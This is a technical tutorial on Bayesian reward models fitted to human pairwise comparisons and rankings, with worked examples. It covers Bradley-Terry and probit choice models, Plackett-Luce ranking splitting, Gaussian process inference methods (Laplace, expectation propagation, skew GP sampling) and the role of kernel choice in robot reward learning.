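# Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks as reward models learned from human comparisons

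## Reward models, human choices and uncertainty

A reward model is a function that scores options, fitted so that the scores explain which options people chose. An option can be a path for a robot arm, a set of design parameters or a chatbot's answer to a question. The fitted function can score options that no person has looked at, and a planner, an optimiser or a training algorithm uses it to search for options with high scores. Engineers use reward models when they cannot write the objective as a formula. For example, nobody has a formula for considerate driving or a helpful answer, but most people shown two drives or two answers can tell which they like better.

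A comparison is a person's judgement that option a is better than option b. Roboticists have also inferred rewards from demonstrations using inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person performs the task and an algorithm works out what the person was aiming at. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, argues that this method needs near-optimal demonstrations but rarely gets them, because remote control is awkward, robots have many joints to steer, and human attention is limited. Someone who cannot steer a robot arm well can still watch two recordings and pick the better one.

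A score out of ten can hold more information than a comparison, but each rater uses the scale differently. Two people who agree about every pair of answers may still give different scores, and one person's idea of a seven can drift over an afternoon. Stretching or shifting a rater's scale doesn't change the order of two options, so it doesn't affect comparisons. However, one comparison carries at most one bit, which Bıyık treats as the main limitation of comparative feedback because human time is the expensive part of robot learning. Researchers have therefore looked for richer comparative questions, such as asking for the best of several options or a full ranking. The labellers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following language model, ranked four to nine answers at a time, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives speed of collection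 as the reason.

When comparison data is limited, many reward functions can explain the same choices about equally well. Ordinary fitting returns one of these functions, while a probabilistic reward model returns a distribution over them, which shows how much each score could change with more comparisons.

### From rewards to choices

A score predicts nothing about people until a second formula, the choice model, turns score differences into probabilities of choice. Write r(a) for the reward of option a, and a ≻ b for the event that a person picks a over b. The most common choice model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, is

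P(a ≻ b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, 1 gives 0.731, 2 gives 0.881, and 3 gives 0.953. The reward difference is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers a.

One route to this formula starts from people who do follow the reward, but see it through noise. Each option's reward receives a random disturbance, and the person picks whichever total is larger. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, describe this family as random utility models ("utility" being the economists' word for reward) and sort its members by the noise they assume. Noise from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, yields Bradley-Terry. Gaussian noise yields the probit model, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone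 in 1927:

P(a ≻ b) = Φ((r(a) − r(b)) / (√2 s)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian and s is the standard deviation of the noise on each option.

The logistic and probit curves are interchangeable for most purposes. With the reward difference divided by 1.7, the probit gives 0.722 and 0.880 at differences of 1 and 2, within a percentage point of the logistic. The curves differ in the tails. At a difference of 5, the worse option wins about once in 150 comparisons under the logistic and about once in 600 under the rescaled probit, so one careless click against a clear favourite moves a probit fit further than a logistic one. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) attributes the popularity of the logistic form to better empirical fit and mathematical convenience. The probit is also convenient in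 some settings, because Gaussian noise combines neatly with Gaussian beliefs about the reward.

Rankings need a formula of their own. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of picks: the person takes the best option from the full set, then the best of what remains, and so on. For three options,

P(a ≻ b ≻ c) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)) + exp(r(c))) × exp(r(b)) / (exp(r(b)) + exp(r(c))).

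With two options, the Plackett-Luce model reduces to Bradley-Terry. The same Gumbel noise generates both. Adding independent Gumbel noise to every reward and sorting the totals produces a Plackett-Luce ranking, as *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) sets out. The formula rests on an assumption from the psychologist Duncan Luce that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. Any pair in a Plackett-Luce ranking, taken alone, therefore obeys Bradley-Terry exactly.

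All of these models give each option a single score, which forces the underlying preferences to be transitive. If a scores above b and b above c, then a scores above c. People's choices do not always follow this rule. Benavoli and Azzimonti discuss people who cannot tell close options apart and people who weigh several conflicting goals. They also describe replacing the score with a function that takes two options and predicts the winner directly. Such a function can represent circular preferences, but it needs a lot of data to learn transitivity where it holds, and it gives an optimiser no score to maximise.

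### A distribution over reward functions

Bayesian fitting has three ingredients. The prior p(r) is a distribution over reward functions before any comparison, and it usually favours functions that change smoothly from one option to similar ones. The likelihood p(D | r) is the probability of the recorded choices D if r were the true reward function, and the choice model supplies it. The posterior is their product, rescaled to sum to one:

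p(r | D) ∝ p(D | r) × p(r).

The posterior gives less weight than the prior to reward functions that make the recorded choices unlikely. If no comparison provides information about an option or similar options, the posterior for that option's reward stays as wide as the prior.

The width of the posterior matters even to someone who wants only a prediction. In a probit model scaled so that a reward difference d gives choice probability Φ(d), a best-fitting difference of 1 between two options predicts that 84.1% of choices will go to the better option. If the posterior for the difference is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the right prediction is the average of Φ(d) over the posterior, which is Φ(1/√2), or 76.0%. With a standard deviation of 2, it falls to 67.3%. The prediction from the single best fit is overconfident because it ignores uncertainty about the reward.

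Two kinds of uncertainty can move a predicted probability towards one half, and collecting more data reduces only one of them. Suppose 1,000 people have compared a and b, and 500 chose each. The model should predict 50%, and another thousand comparisons would not change the prediction. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in the choices themselves. Now suppose nobody has compared c with d or with anything similar. The model should again predict 50%, but a few dozen comparisons might move the prediction to 90%. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data. In the models above, the noise in the choice model represents aleatoric uncertainty and the width of the posterior represents epistemic uncertainty. A reward model with one fitted value per option cannot represent epistemic uncertainty, so its predictions do not distinguish the two cases.

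The source of the aleatoric part is less settled. Sun and colleagues describe one interpretation, in which every option has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias, and the annotator then chooses deterministically, so the noise is disagreement between people. They point out that the same formula can also be derived from fixed scores with noise in the act of comparing. The two interpretations cannot be distinguished using data in which each pair was judged only once, even though the remedies differ. Asking the same person again averages out lapses of attention but does nothing about differences in taste.

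A Gaussian process (GP) is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel, a function k(x, x′) of two options, gives the covariance between their rewards. A common choice is k(x, x′) = v exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²)), in which v sets how much rewards vary overall and ℓ sets how far apart two options must be before their rewards are only weakly correlated. Because the kernel correlates the rewards of nearby options, a comparison that raises the estimated reward of one option also raises the estimates for options near it, by an amount that shrinks with distance. Benavoli and Azzimonti favour GPs for preferences because the reward need not be linear in the options' features, the model adapts its complexity to the data, kernels exist for images and graphs as well as vectors, and the fit includes an uncertainty estimate. They credit Chu and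 Ghahramani with the first GP model of preferences, in 2005.

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) is a neural network with a probability distribution over some or all of its weights instead of one fitted value for each. Write f(x; w) for the reward that a network with weights w assigns to option x. The prior is a distribution over w, often an independent Gaussian for every weight, and the posterior is proportional to this prior times the likelihood of the choices under f(·; w). Each draw of w from the posterior gives a complete reward function. The more these functions disagree about an option's reward relative to others, the less precisely the comparisons have determined it. With a GP, the modeller states assumptions about the reward function directly, through the kernel. With a BNN, the assumptions apply to weights that have no individual meaning, and the resulting prior over functions depends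 on how the architecture turns weights into rewards. However, a BNN can learn which options to treat as similar, and it can start from a pretrained language model.

The choice models work with both Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks without changes. Benavoli and Azzimonti, for example, recommend their own likelihoods to readers who prefer to fit the reward with another machine-learning model.

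### Rankings split into pairs

Software for reward models usually takes pairs as input, so practitioners often split each ranking into all the pairs it implies and treat them as separate comparisons. A ranking a ≻ b ≻ c becomes a ≻ b, a ≻ c and b ≻ c. This changes the probability assigned to the data. Suppose a, b and c have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Under Plackett-Luce, a comes first with probability 0.665 and b then beats c with probability 0.731, so the ranking has probability 0.486. Under Bradley-Terry, the three pairs have probabilities 0.731, 0.881 and 0.731, and treating them as independent gives a product of 0.471.

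The two numbers are close, but the mismatch between independent comparisons and a ranking is larger than their difference suggests. Independent comparisons can form a cycle, with a beating b, b beating c and c beating a. At these rewards the two possible cycles have a combined probability of 0.127, which leaves 0.873 for the six proper rankings. A ranking cannot contain a cycle. Once it places a above b and b above c, the order of a and c is settled, but splitting the ranking into pairs counts that order as new evidence.

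*A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (Han and Xu, 2023) gives formulas that can be used to calculate how much evidence this adds. The evidence is measured by Fisher information, the expected curvature of the log-likelihood. A sharper peak in the log-likelihood gives a narrower posterior. As an example, we can track one of three options with equal rewards.

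- In the ranking, the option has probability 1/3 at the first pick, which contributes 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. With probability 2/3 it is still there for the second pick, where its probability is 1/2, and this contributes 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6. The sum is 7/18.
- In the split version, the option appears in two pairs, each contributing 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The sum is 1/2.

The ratio of 1/2 to 7/18 is 9/7. By symmetry, the same ratio holds for every difference between the three rewards, so splitting the ranking into pairs counts about 29% more information than the ranking contains. If 100 people rank the same three equally good options and the prior is weak, the correct posterior for the difference between two rewards has a standard deviation of 0.185, while the posterior from pairs has a standard deviation of 0.163.

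Splitting rankings into pairs has little effect on the estimate itself. Han and Xu prove that, for full rankings and under conditions on how well the comparisons connect the options, fitting the split pairs still converges on the true rewards. In their simulations, the resulting estimates scatter only slightly more than those from the full Plackett-Luce likelihood. In the example of 100 people, the pairwise estimate has a standard deviation of 0.189, compared with 0.185 for the full likelihood. Only the stated error is wrong, which matters more to anyone who wants a posterior than to people who want a single best fit. This explains why the latter still split rankings into pairs.

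Longer rankings make it worse, as shown in the table below, which extends the same sum to more options of equal reward. The last column assumes that the data outweigh the prior.

| Options ranked | Pairs after splitting | Independent comparisons the ranking is worth | Posterior width from pairs, as a share of the correct width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 0.59 |

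The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and the team ran into a version of the problem. When they shuffled the pairs into one data set, a single pass over it made the reward model overfit. They fixed this by keeping all pairs from one ranking together as a single batch element and averaging their losses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that the averaging also stops prompts with more answers from dominating the loss. The averaged loss works for training, but if it is read as a likelihood, it counts a ranking of nine answers as one comparison, when the ranking is worth about twelve. A posterior built on it would therefore be too wide instead of too narrow.

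One safer method, used in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), is to split each ranking into disjoint pairs, so that no option appears twice. The pairs are then independent, but a ranking of nine options yields only four of them, which carry a third of the ranking's information. Another is to use the Plackett-Luce formula directly, which loses no information and takes little computation, since the log-probability of a ranking of K options has K − 1 terms. Partial rankings need more care than full ones. According to *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016), breaking them into every implied pair with equal weights can give inconsistent estimates, whose error stays above zero even with unlimited data. The posterior is then both too narrow and centred in the wrong place.

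### The case against Bradley-Terry

The Bradley-Terry model suits tournaments, where a modest number of players meet repeatedly. Sun and colleagues question its use in language-model training, where that condition fails. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors judge anonymous chatbots against each other, 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. That is easily enough to estimate a separate score for each model. In a typical preference data set, N answers meet in N/2 comparisons, so each answer appears only once. Estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, far more than such a data set contains when N is large.

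They answer their own objection by pointing out that nobody estimates a separate score for each answer. The reward is a function of features, so evidence about one answer also informs the estimates for answers with similar features. In practice, the features are an embedding, a vector that a language model computes from the text. They prove a rate at which a neural network trained this way with the Bradley-Terry loss converges to the true choice probabilities as data grow, provided the true reward is smooth enough. In a GP, the kernel determines how evidence spreads between similar answers. Learning from sparse comparisons is workable because the reward is assumed to be smooth, and the uncertainty estimate depends on the same assumption.

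Their other criticism is about the purpose of a reward model. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), the conference version of the work, argues that a reward model exists to pick good answers, which requires only ranking them correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would do. A plain classifier should therefore suffice. It learns to predict from a single answer whether that answer was chosen (labelled 1) or rejected (labelled 0), and its log-odds are used as the reward.

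They tested this in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two data sets of helpful and harmless dialogue, scoring each reward model by the quality of the answer it picked out of 500. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry networks, and their lead grew as labels became noisier, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The labels came from existing reward models instead of human annotators, with errors that became rarer as the gap in quality between answers grew, so the runs test the objectives only on that kind of noise, not on human labels. The classifier also has a weakness in principle, because it estimates how often an answer wins, which depends on the answers it was compared with.

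Knowing the order of preference is enough to choose the best option from a fixed list, but not enough once outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the order is a ≻ b ≻ c, and a robot must choose between b for certain and a coin flip between a and c. If the rewards for a, b and c are 2, 1.9 and 0, the robot should take b. If they are 2, 0.1 and 0, it should take the coin flip, even though the order is the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show formally in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that purely ordinal data are not enough to find an optimal policy in a stochastic environment.

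Uncertainty estimates for reward differences also require the sizes of those differences to have meaning. If only the order of rewards has meaning, the posterior probability that a is better than b is still meaningful, but the estimate "a is better than b by 0.4, give or take 0.3" is not, because a transformation that preserves the order can change the 0.4 to any positive number. A choice model, such as Bradley-Terry, gives meaning to the sizes of reward differences.

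### What choices leave undetermined

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, so it also leaves every choice probability unchanged in the Bradley-Terry, probit and Plackett-Luce models. No number of comparisons can therefore reveal the constant. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls it "background" reward that an agent collects whatever it does. Analysts fix the constant by convention. Han and Xu require the rewards to sum to zero, others set one option's reward to zero, and in a Gaussian process the prior determines the constant.

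Comparisons can leave more or less of the reward undetermined than a single additive constant. Language-model data usually compare answers to the same prompt, so any term that depends only on the prompt cancels, and each prompt has its own free constant. Only the smoothness of the fitted function connects the rewards of answers to different prompts, unless annotators also compare across prompts, as Sun and colleagues had their simulated annotators do. Less can be left undetermined in robotics, where the reward of a trajectory is sometimes a sum over time steps. Adding a constant to every step then favours longer trajectories, so comparisons between trajectories of different lengths will reveal it. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons between fragments of every length leave no free constant.

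Doubling both the rewards and the noise also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves this for a probit-type model with a reward and a noise level for every answer. It notes that Bradley-Terry avoids this ambiguity by fixing the noise in advance, which leaves only the additive constant free. The fixed noise sets the unit of reward, so a Bradley-Terry difference of 1 means odds of e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. If one group of annotators is more careful than another, its data will yield larger differences in reward between the same options.

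Skalse and colleagues find that, with unlimited data, people who choose with Bradley-Terry noise reveal more about their preferences than people who never err. How often the noisy choosers pick the worse option shows how much worse it is, whereas perfect choosers reveal only the order of the options. The researchers caution that this result relies heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form. If real annotators' errors take a different form, the inferred differences in value may be wrong.

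The same effect appears in finite data well before choices become perfectly consistent. Suppose 100 people compare a and b. If 60 choose a, the estimated Bradley-Terry difference is 0.41 with a standard error of 0.20. If 99 choose a, the estimate is 4.6 with a standard error of 1.0. If all 100 choose a, the likelihood keeps rising as the difference grows, and only the prior keeps the estimate finite. As agreement increases, it becomes more certain which option is better but less certain by how much. For neural reward models, Sun and colleagues derive a similar bound on the error in a reward difference, which grows in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the choice probability. This factor is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 101 at p = 0.99. They advise comparing options that are close in reward. In a Bayesian neural network, the weights are also harder to sample when the data barely constrain the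 reward scale.

The error bar on a single reward depends on the convention or prior that sets the overall level of the rewards. Suppose the reward difference between two options, a and b, has a posterior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Under a convention that sets r(b) to zero, r(a) has a standard deviation of 0.3 and r(b) has none. Setting r(a) to zero swaps these values. If the rewards must sum to zero, each has a standard deviation of 0.15. Comparisons don't constrain the average of the two rewards, so if the prior gives each reward an independent Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the average keeps its prior spread and each reward has a posterior standard deviation of 0.72. A prior three times as wide would make it 2.1. The difference is 1 ± 0.3 under every convention and would hardly change with the wider prior.

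The error bar on the difference between the rewards of a and b can be checked against people's choices, because it implies a range for the probability that they prefer a to b. Choices cannot test the error bar on a single reward, because its size depends on where the analyst placed the zero. An algorithm that avoids or seeks options with uncertain rewards therefore needs to measure each reward relative to a reference option. With language models, the reference has to be an answer to the same prompt. Otherwise the algorithm will respond to uncertainty about a constant shared by the rewards of all answers to that prompt, which comparisons between those answers cannot reduce.

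## Fitting a Gaussian process to comparisons

It is common to read that Gaussian process inference is exact. This is true when people measure the reward itself. If a rater could report the reward of each of n options plus Gaussian noise of variance s², the prior and the likelihood would both be Gaussian, and so would the posterior. Its mean at any option x would be

k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y,

where y holds the n reports, K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between the rated options, I is the identity matrix, and k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each rated option. A computer gets this from one system of linear equations.

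A comparison records which of two items was preferred, not their rewards. In a probit model, each comparison contributes a factor Φ(·) to the likelihood. This factor is close to zero when the winner's reward is far below the loser's and levels off at one when it is far above. Multiplying a Gaussian by this factor shrinks one side and leaves the other almost unchanged, so the product is skewed rather than Gaussian. Even a full GP, which keeps every entry of K, therefore needs an approximation or a sampling algorithm when the data are comparisons.

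### The Laplace fit

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, replace the lopsided posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak. Take n distinct options and m comparisons among them, and write r for the vector of the n rewards. The prior for r is a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance K. In comparison k, option aₖ beats option bₖ, which has probability Φ(zₖ) with zₖ = (r(aₖ) − r(bₖ)) / (√2 s). The posterior is proportional to the prior times all m of these factors, and its peak is the r that minimises

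S(r) = −Σ ln Φ(zₖ) + ½ rᵀK⁻¹r.

The sum in S is small when the rewards agree with the choices. The other term grows when the rewards are large, or when they vary between similar options in a way the kernel makes unlikely. Chu and Ghahramani prove that S is convex, so a search for its minimum cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global.

Newton's method finds the minimum by fitting a quadratic to S at the current rewards, jumping to the quadratic's lowest point and repeating. It needs the slope and the curvature of S. Comparison k pushes the winner's reward up and the loser's down, each by φ(zₖ)/Φ(zₖ) divided by √2 s, where φ is the standard Gaussian density. Surprising results push harder. The ratio φ/Φ is 0.055 when the current rewards favour the winner by z = 2, and 2.37 when they favour the loser by as much. Let g be the vector of net pushes on the n options and Λ the matrix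 of second derivatives of −Σ ln Φ(zₖ). Each Newton step is then

r ← (K⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹ (Λr + g).

At the peak of the posterior, the gradients of the log-likelihood and the log-prior cancel, which gives r̂ = Kg, where g is the gradient of the log-likelihood at r̂. The same weights gᵢ give an estimate for any other option, r̂(x) = Σ gᵢ k(x, xᵢ). With the usual bell-shaped kernel, the fitted reward function is a sum of bumps, one for each option in the data. A bump points upwards if the option's wins outweigh its losses, with more surprising results counting for more, and downwards otherwise.

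The Laplace approximation sets its covariance to (K⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹, based on the curvature at the peak. Each comparison adds a positive amount to the two diagonal entries of Λ for its options and subtracts the same amount from the two entries that link them. The comparison therefore adds information about the difference between the two rewards but not about their common level.

To predict a new pair, the model needs the mean μ and the variance V of the reward difference. V is the sum of the two options' variances minus twice their covariance. The predicted probability that a beats b is

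Φ(μ / √(2s² + V)).

Here 2s² is the aleatoric part and V the epistemic part.

### One comparison worked through

A single comparison is enough to show what the approximation gets wrong. Suppose someone compares a and b once and picks a. Let d be the reward of a minus the reward of b, with prior N(0, 1), and let the noise be scaled so that √2 s = 1. The likelihood of this choice is then Φ(d).

Newton's method starts at d = 0, moves to 0.487, and reaches the posterior's peak at 0.506 on the next step. The curvature there is 1.512, so the Laplace variance is 1/1.512, or 0.661. The exact posterior has density 2φ(d)Φ(d), which is also the density of the larger of two independent standard Gaussian draws. Its mean is 1/√π, or 0.564, and its variance is 1 − 1/π, or 0.682.

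The exact probability that a wins again is 2/3, and there is a way to see this without integrating anything. A Gaussian variable put through its own cumulative distribution function is uniform, so this prior makes every choice probability between 0 and 1 equally likely. After one success from a uniform start, the expected probability of another is 2/3. (The rule is Pierre-Simon Laplace's, as is the approximation that misses it.)

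| | Mean of d | Variance of d | Probability that a wins again | The same after ten wins out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.564 | 0.682 | 0.667 | 0.917 |
| Laplace | 0.506 | 0.661 | 0.653 | 0.901 |
| Peak alone | 0.506 | none | 0.694 | 0.929 |

The posterior has a longer tail on the right, so its mean lies to the right of its peak. The Laplace approximation centres the Gaussian on the peak and so understates how far *a* is ahead. Using the peak alone ignores the posterior's width, which pushes the prediction towards *a* instead.

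An error of 1.4 percentage points is small, but more data of the same kind doesn't remove it. After ten wins out of ten, the exact mean is 1.586 and the Laplace mean is 1.466, so the predicted chance of an upset is 9.9% instead of 8.3%. If the ten comparisons had split five to five, the posterior would be symmetric and the Laplace mean would be exact. The error arises with lopsided records, and any data set with clear favourites contains many of them.

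### The exact posterior

*A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020) proves that the exact posterior under a probit likelihood is a skew Gaussian process. This is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a skewed version of the multivariate Gaussian. The density 2φ(d)Φ(d) above is the simplest case of this skewed distribution.

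To understand the general case, suppose each of the m comparisons produces a hidden number, equal to the preferred item's reward minus the other item's reward, plus Gaussian noise. We observe only that the number is positive. If we knew all m numbers, ordinary GP regression would give the exact posterior. Given the comparisons, the hidden numbers follow an m-dimensional Gaussian restricted to the region where all of them are positive. The exact posterior is the average of the ordinary regression posteriors over this truncated Gaussian. Benavoli and Azzimonti sample from it by drawing the hidden numbers, putting them through the regression formula, and adding an independent Gaussian draw for the uncertainty that would remain even if the numbers were known.

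The truncation makes the skew GP slow to compute. Normalising the distribution requires the probability that all m hidden numbers are positive, which is an m-dimensional Gaussian integral with no general formula. Predictions need two such integrals, because the probability that a beats b is the probability of the data with that extra result, divided by the probability of the data without it. In the example above, this is 1/3 divided by 1/2. With 200 comparisons, it is a 201-dimensional integral divided by a 200-dimensional one, and each new pair needs another 201-dimensional integral. *Towards Practical Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2023) attributes the slowness of skew GPs to repeated integrals of this kind. Their dimension is the number of comparisons, while the Laplace fit uses matrices whose size is the number of distinct options. For 30 designs compared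 500 times, the skew GP needs a 500-dimensional integral, while the Laplace fit needs a 30 × 30 matrix.

Sampling avoids computing the integrals. Benavoli and Azzimonti use an algorithm called linear elliptical slice sampling. From the current point, which satisfies all the constraints, it draws a new point from the untruncated Gaussian and traces an ellipse through both. It then picks its next point at random from the part of the ellipse that satisfies the constraints. The algorithm never rejects a draw, but successive draws are similar, so a reliable estimate requires many of them. In one example with only 19 comparisons and error-free answers, Benavoli and Azzimonti used 60,000 draws.

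Researchers disagree about whether sampling from the exact posterior is fast enough. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020), which uses the exact posterior to search for the option a person likes best, reports that its method runs faster than its Laplace baseline. *Towards Practical Preferential Bayesian Optimization* calls sampling time a bottleneck. Both can be right, since run time depends on the software, the number of comparisons and the precision the search requires.

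The posterior has an exact closed form when the kernel settings are fixed and the likelihood is probit. Benavoli and Azzimonti note that the logistic likelihood has no equivalent closed form, so anyone who fits a GP with Bradley-Terry must approximate the posterior or use a general-purpose sampler.

### Laplace, expectation propagation, variational inference and sampling

Expectation propagation (EP) also produces a Gaussian, but it approximates the posterior's mean and variance instead of its peak. It assigns each comparison a Gaussian factor and updates the factors in turn, repeatedly. In each update, it replaces the Gaussian factor with the true factor Φ(·), computes the resulting mean and variance, and adjusts the Gaussian factor to reproduce them. With a single comparison, one update gives the exact mean and variance, and EP predicts that a wins again with probability 0.668. The remaining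 error of about 0.002 comes from ignoring the skew. With many overlapping comparisons, the mean and variance are no longer exact, because each update relies on the current approximations to all the other factors.

Variational inference picks the Gaussian that minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the approximation to the posterior. This divergence heavily penalises an approximation for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, so the chosen Gaussian tends to be too narrow. The effect is tiny in the one-comparison example, where the variance is 0.676 instead of the exact 0.682 and the prediction is again 0.668. Variational methods also work with the logistic likelihood and combine well with the sparse GPs that large data sets require.

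Sampling is the only one of the four methods whose error shrinks towards zero with more computation. Benavoli and Azzimonti consider it more accurate for preferences than all three Gaussian approximations because a symmetric distribution cannot match a skewed one.

In robotics, speed often determines the choice of method, since a person may be waiting while the model updates after each answer. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) chose Laplace in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, describing EP as more accurate but slower. Newer work on choosing comparisons still uses standard GPs. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (2026) derives an exact version of one selection rule for them and leaves skew GPs to future work. Laplace's errors seem tolerable for a quick interactive fit, at least if they are as small as in the example. Sampling is easier to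 justify when someone will act on the predicted probability that a clear favourite will lose, because Laplace's relative error is largest for that probability.

### A reward over robot trajectories

A trajectory is a long list of positions and control inputs, and a kernel that compared two trajectories number by number would be of little use. Bıyık and colleagues reduce each trajectory to a few features, such as average speed and the smallest distance to another car, and put the GP over those features. They use only a few to keep the computation manageable.

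One of the tasks in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) is a variant of mini-golf in which a robot arm can hit the ball towards eight targets and each user values the targets differently. A GP can represent any ordering of the targets with two features, the speed and angle of the shot. A reward that is linear in its features would need more, such as the distance to every target. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues add that such features are often designed by hand, so the method moves some of the work from writing a reward to choosing the features it can depend on.

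Comparisons leave the overall level of the reward undetermined, and Bıyık and colleagues remove this freedom through the kernel. They pick an arbitrary reference point x̄ in feature space, require its reward to be zero, and use

k(x, x′) = exp(−θ‖x − x′‖²) − exp(−θ‖x − x̄‖² − θ‖x′ − x̄‖²),

where θ corresponds to 1/(2ℓ²) for a length scale ℓ. The prior variance of a reward is then 1 − exp(−2θ‖x − x̄‖²), which is zero at the reference point and approaches one far away from it. The error bar on each reward becomes the error bar on a difference from the reference, and choices can test that.

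They argue that the fix adds no assumption, because a constant shift can make any reward function zero at x̄. They are right that it doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, but it does change the prior a little. Their kernel is the one a standard GP has after someone has observed that r(x̄) is exactly zero, which is the prior mean. Using it amounts to assuming that the reference is of average quality. The reward difference between two options that are far from each other and from the reference has prior variance 2. If one of the two is the reference, the variance is 1. With the noise scaled as in the one-comparison example, the model predicts that an option that has beaten another ordinary option once has a 73% chance of beating it again. If the option it beat was the reference, the chance is 67%.

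Subtracting r(x̄) from every function drawn from the original GP avoids the asymmetry. This changes the kernel to k(x, x′) − k(x, x̄) − k(x̄, x′) + k(x̄, x̄) but leaves the prior for every reward difference unchanged. The new kernel is a special case of the preference kernel, which gives the covariance between any two reward differences and which Benavoli and Azzimonti credit to Houlsby and colleagues. The asymmetry matters most when there are few comparisons or when the reference is an unusually good or bad option.

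### Choosing the kernel settings

All of this takes the length scale and the noise level as given. Chu and Ghahramani choose them by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability of the recorded choices averaged over all the reward functions that the prior allows. If the length scale is too long, hardly any of those functions can produce the choices. If it is too short, the model spreads its probability over a huge number of possible patterns of choices, and the recorded pattern gets little. The Laplace fit supplies an approximate value,

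exp(−S(r̂)) × |I + KΛ|^(−1/2).

The exponential measures how well the best rewards fit the comparisons, including the penalty from the prior. The determinant factor shrinks as the data narrow the posterior relative to the prior, so it penalizes flexible kernels that need a lot of narrowing. Chu and Ghahramani derive the gradients of this expression and use them to maximize it. They recommend starting from several points because the search can end at different local maxima.

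Choices depend only on the ratio of rewards to noise, so one of the two scales must be fixed. Chu and Ghahramani set the prior variance of the reward to one and estimate the noise, while Benavoli and Azzimonti fix the noise and estimate the variance.

The Laplace approximation distorts the choice of kernel settings as well as the posterior. A single comparison contains no information about how widely rewards vary, because by symmetry the probability that a beats b is 1/2 whatever the prior variance of d. The Laplace formula instead gives 0.496 for a prior variance of 1, 0.455 for 10 and 0.372 for 100. These errors multiply across comparisons of unrelated pairs. With twenty such comparisons, the true marginal likelihood still doesn't depend on the variance, but the approximate one is nearly six times higher at a variance of 1 than at 10. When comparisons are few and scattered, fitting the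 settings this way therefore biases the model towards small reward differences and predictions near one half. Sampling the posterior afterwards does not remove this bias. Benavoli and Azzimonti sample the exact skew GP but still use Laplace to choose the kernel settings.

A kernel can also have a separate length scale for each feature, so that features that don't matter can have little or no effect on the fit. Chu and Ghahramani tested this on five data sets in which the better item in each pair was determined from numerical targets, so the comparisons had none of the noise of human judgement.

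| Data set | Features | Training comparisons | Error, one length scale | Error, one per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyrimidines | 27 | 100 | 14.4% | 16.6% |
| Triazines | 60 | 300 | 17.8% | 18.3% |
| Machine CPU | 6 | 500 | 12.1% | 12.9% |
| Boston Housing | 13 | 700 | 12.9% | 10.4% |
| Abalone | 10 | 1,000 | 17.3% | 17.4% |

Separate length scales clearly helped on Boston Housing. Chu and Ghahramani describe the results on the other four datasets as comparable, though the single length scale did slightly better on all of them. The largest of these gaps is on Pyrimidines, where the fit had to determine 27 length scales from 100 comparisons. Error rates there varied by about two percentage points between random draws of the training data, so the gap is weak evidence at best. Still, one would expect such a gap when fitting so many settings to so little data. A reward model for a new user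 of a robot may have even fewer comparisons.

Picking the single best settings also discards the uncertainty about them, so error bars computed with one chosen length scale are conditional on that length scale being right. Chu and Ghahramani say a full Bayesian treatment would average predictions over all plausible settings, but that this could take too much computation.

### What the kernel assumes

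The kernel determines which options count as similar, and when there are few comparisons, it largely determines the predicted rewards. Suppose a heating system learns which room temperature someone prefers. The prior for each reward has mean 0 and variance 1, and comparisons have effectively established that 17 and 19 degrees both have a reward of 1. Nobody has compared 18 degrees with anything. With the usual bell-shaped kernel, the prediction for 18 degrees depends on the length scale ℓ as follows.

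| Length scale ℓ, in degrees | Predicted reward at 18 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.007 |

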